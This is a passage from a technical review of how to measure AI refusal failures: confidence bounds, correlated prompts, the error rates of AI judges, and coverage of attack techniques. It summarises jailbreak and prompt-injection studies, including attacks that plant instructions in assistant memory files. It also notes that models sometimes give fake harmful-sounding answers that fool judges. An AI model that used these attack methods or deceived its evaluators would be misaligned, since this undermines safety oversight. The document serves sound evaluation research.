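Suppose the 10,000 clean prompts are 100 variants of each of 100 seed requests, and results for variants of the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the effective sample is about 198 prompts and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 1.5%. In 10 million prompts, that would allow about 150,000 failures instead of 3,000. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 10.9 and a bound of 0.33%, because each request has so many variants.

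Corrections of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. In the reading-comprehension test DROP, many questions share a passage, and Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error about three times as large, which is a design effect of about nine. Neither study tested refusals, and the correlation for refusals could be higher or lower.

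Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the zero-failure formula is only a rough method. The design effect corrects a variance, whereas the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures. A more principled model gives each seed request its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1. With the same correlation of 0.5, that model gives a bound of about 0.58%, so the rough method overstated the bound by a factor of two to three. Both bounds are still far above 0.03%.

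Both calculations need a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a test with no failures. If every result is a refusal, there is no variance between or within seed requests, and the formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero. The tester must then either use a value from another test that did produce failures, perhaps one on an earlier model, and assume that it applies, or do without ρ and count each seed request as one trial. With the second method, a hundred seed requests with no failures give a bound of about 3%, which holds whatever the correlation, provided that the seed requests are themselves a random sample.

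Seed requests often aren't random draws, since testers tend to choose them by hand. A tester may also care only about the requests on the list. The differences between seed requests then don't matter, because the test has covered each one equally. If the variants of each request are independent draws from the generator, the original bound of 0.03% applies to new variants of those 100 requests. For other requests of the same kind, the same 10,000 refusals support a bound of only about 3%.

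An adaptive search is an extreme case of related prompts, since the whole search counts as a single draw. Few testers have the resources to run many searches, and if five searches all find no failures, the upper bound on the share of searches that would find one is still 45%.

A few searches can still be informative if the tester knows how well the search works. In Kaur's illustration, a search succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. A failed search is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If the search also succeeds 85% of the time against acceptable models, the ratio falls to 1.5. To measure the 90% success rate, a tester has to run the search on a model known to have the weakness, which Kaur says developers almost never report doing.

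### Stopping early and picking the best run

The bounds so far assume that the tester chose n in advance and reports whatever happened. The bound for a clean run still holds if the tester checks after every prompt and stops at any point, as long as n is the number of prompts actually sent. It is wrong only if the run stayed clean past the point where a clean run was less than 5% likely at the true failure rate, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

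A run with no failures is much weaker evidence than it appears if the report omits earlier runs that had failures. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.03%, so a run of 10,000 prompts has a 5% chance of producing no failures. A tester who discards each run with a failure and starts again has a 40% chance of getting at least one failure-free run in ten. Allowing for this selection raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.030% to 0.053%, but it is better to report all ten runs together, as 100,000 prompts with around 30 failures.

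The same thing can happen without any intent to mislead. A developer who finds a failure may patch the model, test it on fresh prompts and repeat until a test finds no failures. The last test is a fair test of a new model if the patches work, but if they do nothing, the developer has in effect retested the same model until it passed by chance.

Stopping at the first failure biases the estimate in the other direction. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the tester reports one failure divided by the number of prompts tried. Over many such tests, the reported rates average about 0.7%, roughly seven times the true rate. About half of the excess comes from the 1% or so of tests in which the first failure occurs within the first dozen prompts.

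A tester may also keep testing after a failure until the interval looks satisfactory. An ordinary 95% interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the true rate when the sample size is fixed in advance. If the tester recalculated the interval after every prompt indefinitely, it would miss the true rate at some point with probability 1, and a tester who is free to choose when to stop could stop at that point.

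Anytime-valid methods solve this problem by producing a sequence of intervals with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true rate. One way to build the sequence is to compare how probable the results so far are under each candidate rate with how probable they are under a mixture of all possible rates. If a candidate is the true rate, there is at most a 5% chance that the results will ever be 20 times as probable under the mixture as under the candidate. The tester can therefore discard any candidate once this happens, and can stop testing at any time for any reason.

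The extra freedom makes the bound looser. With a mixture that weights all rates equally, 10,000 clean prompts give an upper bound of 0.12% instead of 0.03%. A mixture that favours low rates can lower the bound considerably, but the tester has to choose it before seeing the results. These methods correct only for the choice of when to stop, not for runs that the tester left out.

### One attempt and many

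The failure rate in these formulas is the chance of a failure when the tester sends one prompt and gets one response. Many published figures are instead ASR@N, the share of seed requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If each attempt on seed request i succeeds independently with probability pᵢ, then

ASR@N = average over i of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

A seed request that succeeds 1% of the time on one attempt succeeds 98% of the time within 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Llama 2 13B-chat, an older open model. One attack varied the model's sampling settings and had a reported ASR of 89%. The other added a computed string of text to the request and had a reported ASR of 31%. But the first attack got 392 responses to every request, eight from each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked out the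 most promising one. The second got a single response. It would have been fairer to give the second attack 392 tries too, which was possible because it had produced a sequence of 500 strings for each request.

Chouldechova and colleagues then measured how often repetition succeeds without an attack. They took 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues and sent them unchanged to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for single attempts with the same requests, and 88% for the best of the 17 attack methods they tried on that model. The judges were not identical, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, and many of the 160 requests were fairly innocent. Still, much of the attacks' apparent effectiveness could have come from the number of tries.

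Current trackers often report the one-attempt rate. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety tests of new models, gives the "chance of a break within one attempt" for requests for help with chemical weapons. The rate is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in the autumn of 2026. These averages don't show how likely someone who keeps trying is to succeed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the rate after 100 independent attempts could be from 1.4%, if the same few requests always succeed and the rest never do, to 76%, if every request is equally likely to succeed. Narrowing that range requires data on repeated attempts at the same requests.

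A report can also mix up the two quantities by accident. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported four cases in which a response was more harmful than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 prompts is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic didn't report how many of those were harmful. If a prompt counted as a case when any of its five responses was harmful, that number could have been anywhere from 4 to 20 out of 1,640, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response.

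### Two recent tests

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the AI company Scale sent 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts to six models in September 2026. People wrote all the prompts, which covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each prompt was a single message with no follow-up. A language model judged the responses, counting one as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The model with the most violations, which was open-weight (anyone can download and run it), produced them on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the two lowest rates were below 1%.

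If the prompts were independent and each model answered each one once, 44% would be about 814 failures, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 42% to 46%. The prompts probably aren't independent, since many share a capability and a tactic. If they were spread evenly over the 160 combinations, and results within each combination had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would be about 1.4 times as wide. The extra width makes no practical difference when comparing 44% with 1%.

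It matters more for the two best models. A rate below 1% means at most 18 failures out of 1,849. The one-sided upper bound is about 1.4% with 18 failures and 0.16% with none. Either result would be good evidence that failures aren't common, but even the 0.16% bound would allow up to 16,000 failures in 10 million prompts like these.

There may also be too little data to rank the two models. Suppose one failed on 6 prompts and the other on 14. If no prompt caused both to fail, equally good models would show a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time by chance. If the 6 were all among the 14, the models would differ on 8 prompts, with the same model failing each time, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, which is why Miller advises comparing two models question by question when both have answered the same questions.

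The population behind these rates is hard to define because nobody drew the 1,849 prompts at random from the messages that attackers send. The intervals apply to hypothetical further prompts that the same kind of writers would produce from the same list of capabilities and tactics. For the 1,849 prompts themselves, the only uncertainty is in the responses and the judging. The test did not measure how the models would respond to an attacker who follows up a refusal. Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring whole conversations because attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless.

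The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026 is harder to convert into a failure rate. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals. If refusals counted double, for example, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones would score 96, and so would a model that refuses 96% and answers 96%. The second model fails on four times as many harmful requests as the first. A binomial bound on the failure rate therefore has to be calculated from the refusal rate and the number of harmful requests, rather than from the index.

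*FORTRESS*, a public evaluation by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), contains 500 adversarial prompts about national security and public safety, written with the help of experts. If the adapted version in the index keeps all 500, a model that refuses them all could still have a failure rate of up to 0.6% on prompts of that kind. Adding results from the other evaluations, if they also had no failures, would lower this bound, but it would then apply to prompts mixed in the same proportions as in the index.

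Artificial Analysis deliberately kept that mixture narrow. It chose harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and left out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment. A high refusal rate therefore describes how a model handles clear-cut requests under well-known techniques. Requests where it is unclear whether the user is an attacker or a defender belong to a different population, which Scale's cyber-misuse prompts come closer to representing.

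## How labelling errors change what a test detects

A test counts the responses that its judge flags, and this count can differ from the number of failures in either direction. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures that the judge flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If a is the true failure rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected result with one attempt per request is

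observed rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the judge has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. In 10,000 responses there are about 10 failures, and the judge flags 8 of them along with about 100 harmless responses. The observed rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and only about 7% of the flagged responses are real failures. If a developer eliminated every failure, the observed rate would fall only to 1%. With a true failure rate of 30%, the same judge would give an observed rate of 24.7%, and 97% of the flagged responses would be real failures. A judge can therefore do well on a validation set full of harmful responses and still measure rare failures poorly.

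Repeated attempts make it more likely that a seed request will get at least one false alarm. If a model never fails but the judge has an independent 1% chance of flagging each response, about 63% of seed requests will have at least one flag after 100 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports this kind of inflation for Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest once each attack's rate was multiplied by the share of its flags that people confirmed.

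### What a clean result supports

If the judge flags nothing, there are no false alarms to worry about, only missed failures. A prompt produces a flagged failure with probability TPR × a, so the zero-failure bound applies to that product, and

upper bound on a = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / TPR

If a judge catches 60% of failures, 10,000 prompts without a flag put an upper bound of about 0.05% on the failure rate, compared with 0.03% if the judge catches every failure. Over 10 million prompts, that allows about 5,000 failures instead of 3,000.

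The 60% TPR is itself an estimate. Suppose it comes from a judge that caught 30 of 50 known failures. If the tester allows a 2.5% risk of error for the TPR and another 2.5% for the test, the TPR could be as low as 45%, and the bound rises to 0.08%.

If nobody has measured the TPR, a clean result gives no bound, because a judge that never flags anything would pass every model. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, draws this conclusion about a batch in which the judge flagged nothing.

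A judge that misses compliance can make a model's failure rate look much too low. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judges label the same 900 responses from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that is cheap to run as a judge, labelled none of them as compliance. Taken at face value, that result would put an upper bound of 0.33% on the failure rate. The reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 14% of the responses as compliance, and a small human-labelled sample suggested 28%. Yet Llama agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the responses, mostly because both recognised the refusals. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each judge used each label, which needs no extra labelling and would have exposed the problem.

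### Correcting an observed rate

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

a = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction for AI judges and notes that Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. It requires a judge that is more likely to flag a failure than a harmless response. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when these two probabilities are close, because small errors are then divided by a small number.

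Rare failures are hard to measure even when the two rates are far apart. In the running example, the calculation subtracts an FPR of 1% from an observed rate of 1.08%, so the result depends on a difference of 0.08 percentage points. Suppose the judge flagged 10 of 1,000 responses that people had labelled harmless. The 95% interval for the FPR runs from 0.48% to 1.83%. At the lower end, the corrected failure rate is 0.75%, more than seven times the true rate, and at the upper end it is negative. If the true failure rate were 30%, the same uncertainty would give corrected rates between 29.3% and 30.5%.

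More human labels help, but people would have to label about 250,000 harmless responses to bring the standard error from the FPR alone down to a quarter of the true failure rate. Even if the tester knew both error rates exactly, chance variation in the 10,000 test responses would leave a standard error of 0.13%, which is larger than the true failure rate of 0.1%.

Having people read every flagged response is usually more practical. In the example, they would read about 108, discard 100 and keep the 8 real failures. This removes the false positives but does not reveal how many failures the judge missed.

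The only way to find out how many failures a judge missed is to read some of the responses it passed. *Escaping Alignment* reports a human audit of a sample from 4 million responses that two judges had classified. Only 14% of one judge's flags were real failures, compared with 79% of the other's. Of 96 labelled responses that both judges had passed, 3 were harmful. That rate implies about 120,000 missed failures among the 3.8 million responses that both judges passed, compared with about 29,000 failures that at least one judge caught. Because the estimate is based on only three cases, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 40,000 to 340,000, so most of the uncertainty about the tested model's failure rate comes from responses that neither judge flagged.

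### Equal accuracy, different scores

Studies often summarise a judge by its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, but accuracy does not show whether the errors raise or lower the ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail on 50% of requests. The judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, but it gives one system an ASR of 60% and the other 46%. These figures imply that it catches 90% of the first system's failures and flags 30% of its harmless responses, compared with 76% and 16% for the second.

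The example is hypothetical, but judges do disagree about which model is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave an attack an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. The same study found that both judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for compliance.

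A tester who corrects two models' scores with a single TPR and FPR assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target system and each attack method.

### How accurate judges are on adversarial responses

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured these error rates and got very different results. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four open judges on 100 responses, half of them harmful. WildGuard missed 1 of the 50 harmful responses, and HarmBench's judge missed 6. Another model then rewrote the responses as stories, and a human annotator confirmed that their labels still applied. On the rewritten responses, WildGuard missed 6 and HarmBench's judge missed 18. Generators often wrap requests in stories, so a tester who validates a judge on plainly written responses may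 overestimate its TPR.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) ran seven judges on about 35,000 responses to Chinese prompts altered by 21 types of attack.

| Judge | Share of failures caught (TPR) | Share of harmless responses flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 45.4% | 6.8% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% |
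| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% |

Qwen3Guard can also label a response disputed, which the table counts as harmless. Counting disputed responses as failures would raise its TPR to 60.2% and its FPR to 14.9%. With the error rates in the table and a true failure rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of the responses flagged by any judge would be real failures.

WildGuard caught 98% of failures in the first study and 23% in the second. The studies differed in language, harms and attacks, and some of the gap may reflect different policies rather than mistakes. For example, Yang and colleagues count a faithful translation of a sentence praising smoking as unsafe, but a judge trained on another policy might reasonably allow it. Their reference labels also came largely from other AI models, and three experts audited a sample. A TPR therefore describes a judge on a particular set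 of responses under a particular policy, and may not carry over to another test.

The errors also depend heavily on the type of attack. The two attacks with the highest failure rates in the Chinese study hid text in the first characters of successive lines or phrases. Their failure rates averaged 91% and 70% across the target models, but no judge caught more than 26% of the failures from the first or 14% from the second. A tester relying on one of these judges could easily rank the most effective attack among the weakest. PolyGuard flagged more than 98% of the harmless responses to three role-play attacks, so its apparent success at catching failures from those attacks is misleading.

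Small general-purpose judges made similar errors on responses to fictional prompts. Bin Safi's reference judge labelled 26 of Qwen2.5-7B's responses to these prompts as compliant, but neither Llama-3.1-8B nor Gemma-2-9B labelled any of the 26 that way. They usually labelled compliant answers as evasions, possibly because the instructions described evasion as deflecting into fiction or educational overviews and the judges matched the style rather than the content.

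The most pessimistic result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models under five attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four judges did little better than chance. HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unaltered requests. By contrast, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found that the same judge agreed with people on 88% of 400 responses.

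The choice of responses to label partly explains the near-chance result. In that study, people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This excluded the plain refusals, which are the easiest to judge, so the accuracy figures describe difficult cases rather than a whole test. It also left no way to measure how many failures StrongREJECT missed. But the lack of refusals can't fully explain the result, because Mu also tried 330 responses with no refusals, and the best judge, JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, still agreed with people on 95%. A judge from JailbreakBench agreed with people on 85.5% of the same responses, but only 73 of the 330 were successful attacks, so calling every response harmless would have scored 78%. Of the responses that judge flagged, 35% were flagged wrongly.

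Newer models also label the same attempts differently. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used five frontier models as judges of the same 6,840 attempts. GPT-6 Astra Pro labelled 66.5% of them harmful, and Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 20.0%. The study confirmed a success only if at least four of the five judges agreed.

Such a rule can greatly reduce false positives if the judges err independently. With five independent judges, each with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, requiring four votes lowers the FPR to about 0.003% and the TPR only to 74%. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. On some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. A panel may therefore be much less reliable than its agreement suggests.

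### Partial compliance and useless answers

Judges also differ over responses that give only some of the steps or surround them with warnings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* rates responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counts partial compliance (3) as harmful. Mu treats partial success as success when comparing judges with people, although one of the six judges, JailMeter, requires a sufficiently complete answer.

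The threshold for counting a response as a successful attack can change the ASR more than many labelling errors would. For the responses from Qwen2.5-7B, Bin Safi's reference judge classified 52% as something other than a refusal but only 17% as compliance. An ASR that counts every non-refusal would therefore be about three times as high as one that counts only compliance. Evaluators must also decide where refusal ends and evasion begins. Some responses to requests for ways to steal card data explained how to protect it instead, and classifying these as evasions raised one judge's share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points.

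Other answers sound harmful but would be no use to an attacker. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work finding that many supposed successes were invented or unusable instructions, and that models sometimes give deceptive answers that sound harmful enough to fool a judge. But the paper's own labellers counted such answers as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its code would not run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) also counts an attempt that helps only a little.

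That definition makes sense for measuring whether a model is willing to help. But if an answer counts as a failure only when it provides real help, flagging a useless answer is a false positive. The same verdicts can therefore give a judge a low FPR in one study and a high one in another. StrongREJECT tries to separate useful answers from useless ones by scoring how specific and convincing they are, but a wrong recipe can be both. Someone has to check whether the instructions would work, as the GAO investigators did with experts.

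### Seed requests that were never harmful

Harmless seed requests make an ASR misleading even when the judge recognises compliance perfectly. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in Chu and colleagues' 160 requests, which were supposed to violate companies' usage policies, with ten requests for each of 16 categories. Without any attack, one model's ASR on these requests reached 52%, and some categories reached 80% to 94%. One of the supposedly harmful requests was for tips on using adult dating apps.

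The audit then compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy from around the time of the original study. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, complying with two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Many only asked whether the model could do something forbidden, so a simple "yes" could count as a successful attack. Llama 3 refused the one request that was clearly a violation. Chu and colleagues had highlighted this category because its ASR exceeded 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 even though OpenAI explicitly prohibited such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the measurement does not support that conclusion.

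Harmless seed requests set a minimum ASR for any model that answers them. Suppose 20% of the requests are harmless and a model always answers them. Even if it refuses every harmful request, its ASR is 20%, and it can lower that figure only by refusing requests it should answer. Harmless requests also make differences between models look smaller. Failure rates of 1% and 5% on the harmful requests become ASRs of 20.8% and 24%. Correcting for the judge's TPR and FPR does not help if they measure how well the judge recognises compliance, because the model did comply with the harmless requests. The tester has to check, before the test, that answering each seed request would break a stated policy.

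### What certificates for judges promise

Two papers from November 2026 offer statistical guarantees about a judge's errors. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) caps the share of attacks that a judge misses (1 − TPR). Its judges screen for prompt injections and leaks of confidential information, but the same calculation would work for failures to refuse.

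The simpler of the two methods writes 20 sets of instructions for the judge and tests each on held-out labelled attacks. It discards any set whose Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the miss rate exceeds the chosen cap of 10%, 20% or 30%, then picks the remaining set that lets through the most harmless cases. The guarantee allows a 10% chance of error, which the method divides among the 20 candidates because each is another chance to pass by luck. As a result, even a judge that misses nothing must be tested on at least 51 attacks to qualify under the 10% cap. In 4 of 12 prompt-injection settings, no candidate qualified. The second method uses earlier results to write better instructions, with strict limits on how much the search can learn from the held-out attacks, and it found a qualifying judge in all 12 settings.

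A certificate of this kind would supply the lower limit on the TPR needed to bound the failure rate when a test flags nothing. If the miss rate is at most 10%, the TPR is at least 90%, and 10,000 prompts with no flags bound the failure rate at about 0.033%. Because the chances of error add up, combining a 95% bound with a 90% certificate guarantees only 85% confidence.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds a judge's overall error rate instead. The method adjusts an existing safety classifier on labelled responses and compresses the adjustment into as few bits as possible. The bound depends on the error rate on those responses, the number of responses and the length of the compressed adjustment. Few adjustments have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them would fit the labelled data well by luck. The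 same data can therefore be used for both training and certification. By the paper's formula, a classifier with an 80-bit adjustment that made no errors on 792 responses would have a certified error rate of at most about 8.4%, with 95% confidence.

Real judges make errors. On BeaverTails, a collection of about 300,000 labelled examples, judges with the most compact adjustments had certified error rates of at most 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the judge. Ordinary fine-tuning, whose adjustments took 0.8 million to 28 million bits to describe, gave a useless bound of 100%. Even a tight bound on overall error does little to limit how many rare failures a judge misses. If 0.1% of responses are failures, a judge that flags nothing has an error rate of 0.1%, so a judge could miss every failure and still meet a 17% error bound.

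Both guarantees assume that the labelled examples and the future ones are independent draws from the same fixed distribution. For Lamb and colleagues, the target model, its sampling settings, its system prompt and the distribution of prompts must therefore all stay the same. Patching the model or switching generators would require a new certificate, and a generator that learns during the test breaks the assumption. Jawad and colleagues likewise exclude adaptive attackers and changes in the mix of attacks.

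The assumption is hardest to satisfy for a model that rarely fails. If it fails once in 10,000 responses, collecting 51 failures takes about half a million responses. People would have to read them all, because using the judge to find failures would leave out the ones it misses. A tester is more likely to use failures from older models or known attacks, and the certificate then applies to those failures, which may be much easier for the judge to recognise.

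## How coverage of the prompt space is measured

Even a perfect judge can evaluate only the responses to prompts that the generator wrote. Testers use coverage measures to find out what the generator left untried. These measures replace the huge number of possible prompts with something small enough to count, such as a list of risk categories or known attack techniques.

### Categories and grids

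The simplest measure is the share of risk categories reached, which Wei and colleagues write as

C = (1/k) Σⱼ 1[maxₓ Vⱼ(x) > τⱼ]

where k is the number of categories (six in their case), Vⱼ(x) is the detector's score for prompt x in category j, and τⱼ is the detection threshold. The bracket equals 1 if any prompt exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. They gave five methods the same query budget against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model.

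| Method | Vulnerabilities found | Categories reached |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5 | 4 of 6 |
| Human experts | 12 | 5 of 6 |
| Attack templates | 18 | 6 of 6 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attack | 23 | 6 of 6 |
| Wei and colleagues' system | 47 | 6 of 6 |

Three methods have full coverage, although one found more than twice as many vulnerabilities as either of the others. The templates count as covering their sixth category because of a single vulnerability. Coverage is better for identifying when a method neglects categories. When Wei and colleagues removed the coverage requirement from their system, it still found 44 vulnerabilities, but in only two categories.

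A grid of categories and techniques, like the one in Rainbow Teaming, is harder to fill. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) crosses nine risk categories with twelve attack strategies and counts how many of the 108 pairs contain a successful attack. Its targets are AI assistants that keep instructions and memories in files between sessions. An "inject" test checks whether a malicious web page or email can get the assistant to write the attacker's instructions into those files. A "trigger" test starts with the instructions already there and checks whether they cause harm. An unguided generator tends to return to the same few pairs, so the program regularly shows it how many samples each pair has and directs it to those with few.

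Li and colleagues report more than 95 filled pairs for trigger tests and 65 for inject tests within the first 500 successful attacks. However, their graph plots coverage against generated samples rather than successful attacks. After 1,500 samples, 46% of trigger attacks and 20% of inject attacks had succeeded. At those rates, 500 generated samples of each kind would contain about 230 trigger successes and 100 inject successes. If every success landed in a random pair, they would fill about 95 and 65 pairs, as reported, and the lower inject figure would reflect only the smaller number of successes. But if the 500 are successes, random placement would fill about 107 pairs, so the inject attacks were concentrated in about 60% of the grid.

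The percentage also depends on how finely the tester divides the grid. Li and colleagues' finished benchmark has 330 cases and fills 100 of the 108 pairs, or 93%. They also classify attacks by stage (inject or trigger) and by which of five kinds of file they use, which splits the 108 pairs into 1,080 combinations. Only 300 of the cases have a stage and a file, so the benchmark covers at most 28% of the finer grid.

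### Technique coverage beside the success rate

Damianakis and Psounis argue that evaluations should report technique coverage beside ASR, because a robust model has to resist every technique. Let R_c be the share of scenarios that a model survives when the attacker uses only techniques from class c. A test that tries only the classes in a set S can at best find the weakest of those, and

min over S of R_c ≥ min over all classes of R_c

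Leaving classes out can therefore make a model look more robust than it is, but never less. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker could use that technique too, but evidently did not make full use of it.

The measure is the share of the taxonomy's 34 techniques that appear in at least one successful attack. An AI model labelled each successful text in three separate calls, without being told which attacker wrote it, and a label normally counted if two of the calls agreed. The table compares AutoPI's sweep of the taxonomy with PIMiner, which draws on a library of attack strategies, and Climbing the Hill, which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning. All three attacked the open model Qwen3.6-35B.

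| Attacker | Scenarios broken at equal computing cost | Techniques in all successes | Average number of techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI | 42.9% | 31 of 34 | 22.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 | 20.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 | 16.5 |

Climbing the Hill broke the most scenarios with the fewest techniques, and over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. This is good evidence that ASR is a poor measure of variety. The evidence for AutoPI's lead is weaker, because AutoPI generates its attacks from the same taxonomy that defines the score. Damianakis and Psounis checked for this by comparing equal numbers of successes, which cut the lead over PIMiner from nine techniques to 2.5. When they compared the texts without the taxonomy, PIMiner tied with AutoPI or beat it, depending on the language model used to represent them. AutoPI did lead on scenarios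 that a standard attack had failed to break.

*ASPIRE* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), another study of prompt injection, also reports that a higher success rate can come with less variety. A search that only reworked earlier attacks had an ASR of 45.5% and found 24 unique vulnerabilities, while one that only explored had an ASR of 40.0% and found 81. Three defences removed between 7% and 19% of the unique vulnerabilities, and none reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

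Labels taken from the generator's instructions, as in Rainbow Teaming's grid, would have been less reliable. Only 78% of the successful attacks in AutoPI's sweep showed the technique the generator had been instructed to use.

Like category coverage, technique coverage is low for a robust target even when the test is thorough. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios, and its successes covered 9 techniques, although it tried all 34 in the scenarios it failed to break. A refusal test should report both the share of techniques tried and the share that produced a failure. A thorough test of a model that refuses everything would report 100% for the first and 0% for the second.

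### Entropy and distance between texts

The share of categories reached ignores how evenly the failures are spread. *ASPIRE* reports two measures of evenness:

H = −(Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ) / ln K

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

Here K is the number of categories and pₖ is the share of confirmed vulnerabilities in category k. H, the normalised Shannon entropy, runs from 0 when all vulnerabilities fall in one category to 1 when they are spread evenly. D, the Gini-Simpson index, is the probability that two vulnerabilities drawn at random belong to different categories. The measures compare as follows for 100 vulnerabilities in four categories.

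| Failures in each category | Categories reached | H | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Entropy shows that the failures in the first row are unevenly spread, even though they cover every category. But four failures, one in each category, would score the same as the hundred in the last row. A thorough test of a model with one serious weakness should find most of the model's failures there, so an even spread isn't always a good sign.

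A tester without a list of categories can use a program to sort prompts into clusters. The program converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and groups nearby prompts. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) sorted harmful requests into 14 clusters and compared them with 14 categories of cyberattack. Password cracking fell mainly into one cluster, while malware and social engineering were each spread over several. A tester could therefore raise a test's entropy by asking about many kinds of malware, even while using the same technique every time.

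Other studies skip the clusters and average the distance between embeddings. *OpenRT* (2026), a red-teaming framework, calculates

d = average over all pairs i, j of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

where eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th successful prompt and cos is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. *OpenRT* treats a higher average as a sign that the attacker explored a broader range of strategies.

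However, the distance between two prompts depends mostly on what they ask for rather than how they ask. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts based on 50 AdvBench requests. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, prompts that made the same request with different strategies had an average similarity of 0.65, while prompts that made different requests with the same strategy averaged only 0.35. Since distance is one minus similarity, a test that used one strategy on many requests would have an average distance of about 0.65, and a test that used many strategies on one request would have an average distance of about 0.35. The first test would look almost twice as diverse, even though it used only one strategy. The pattern was the same with a second embedding model and a second list of strategies.

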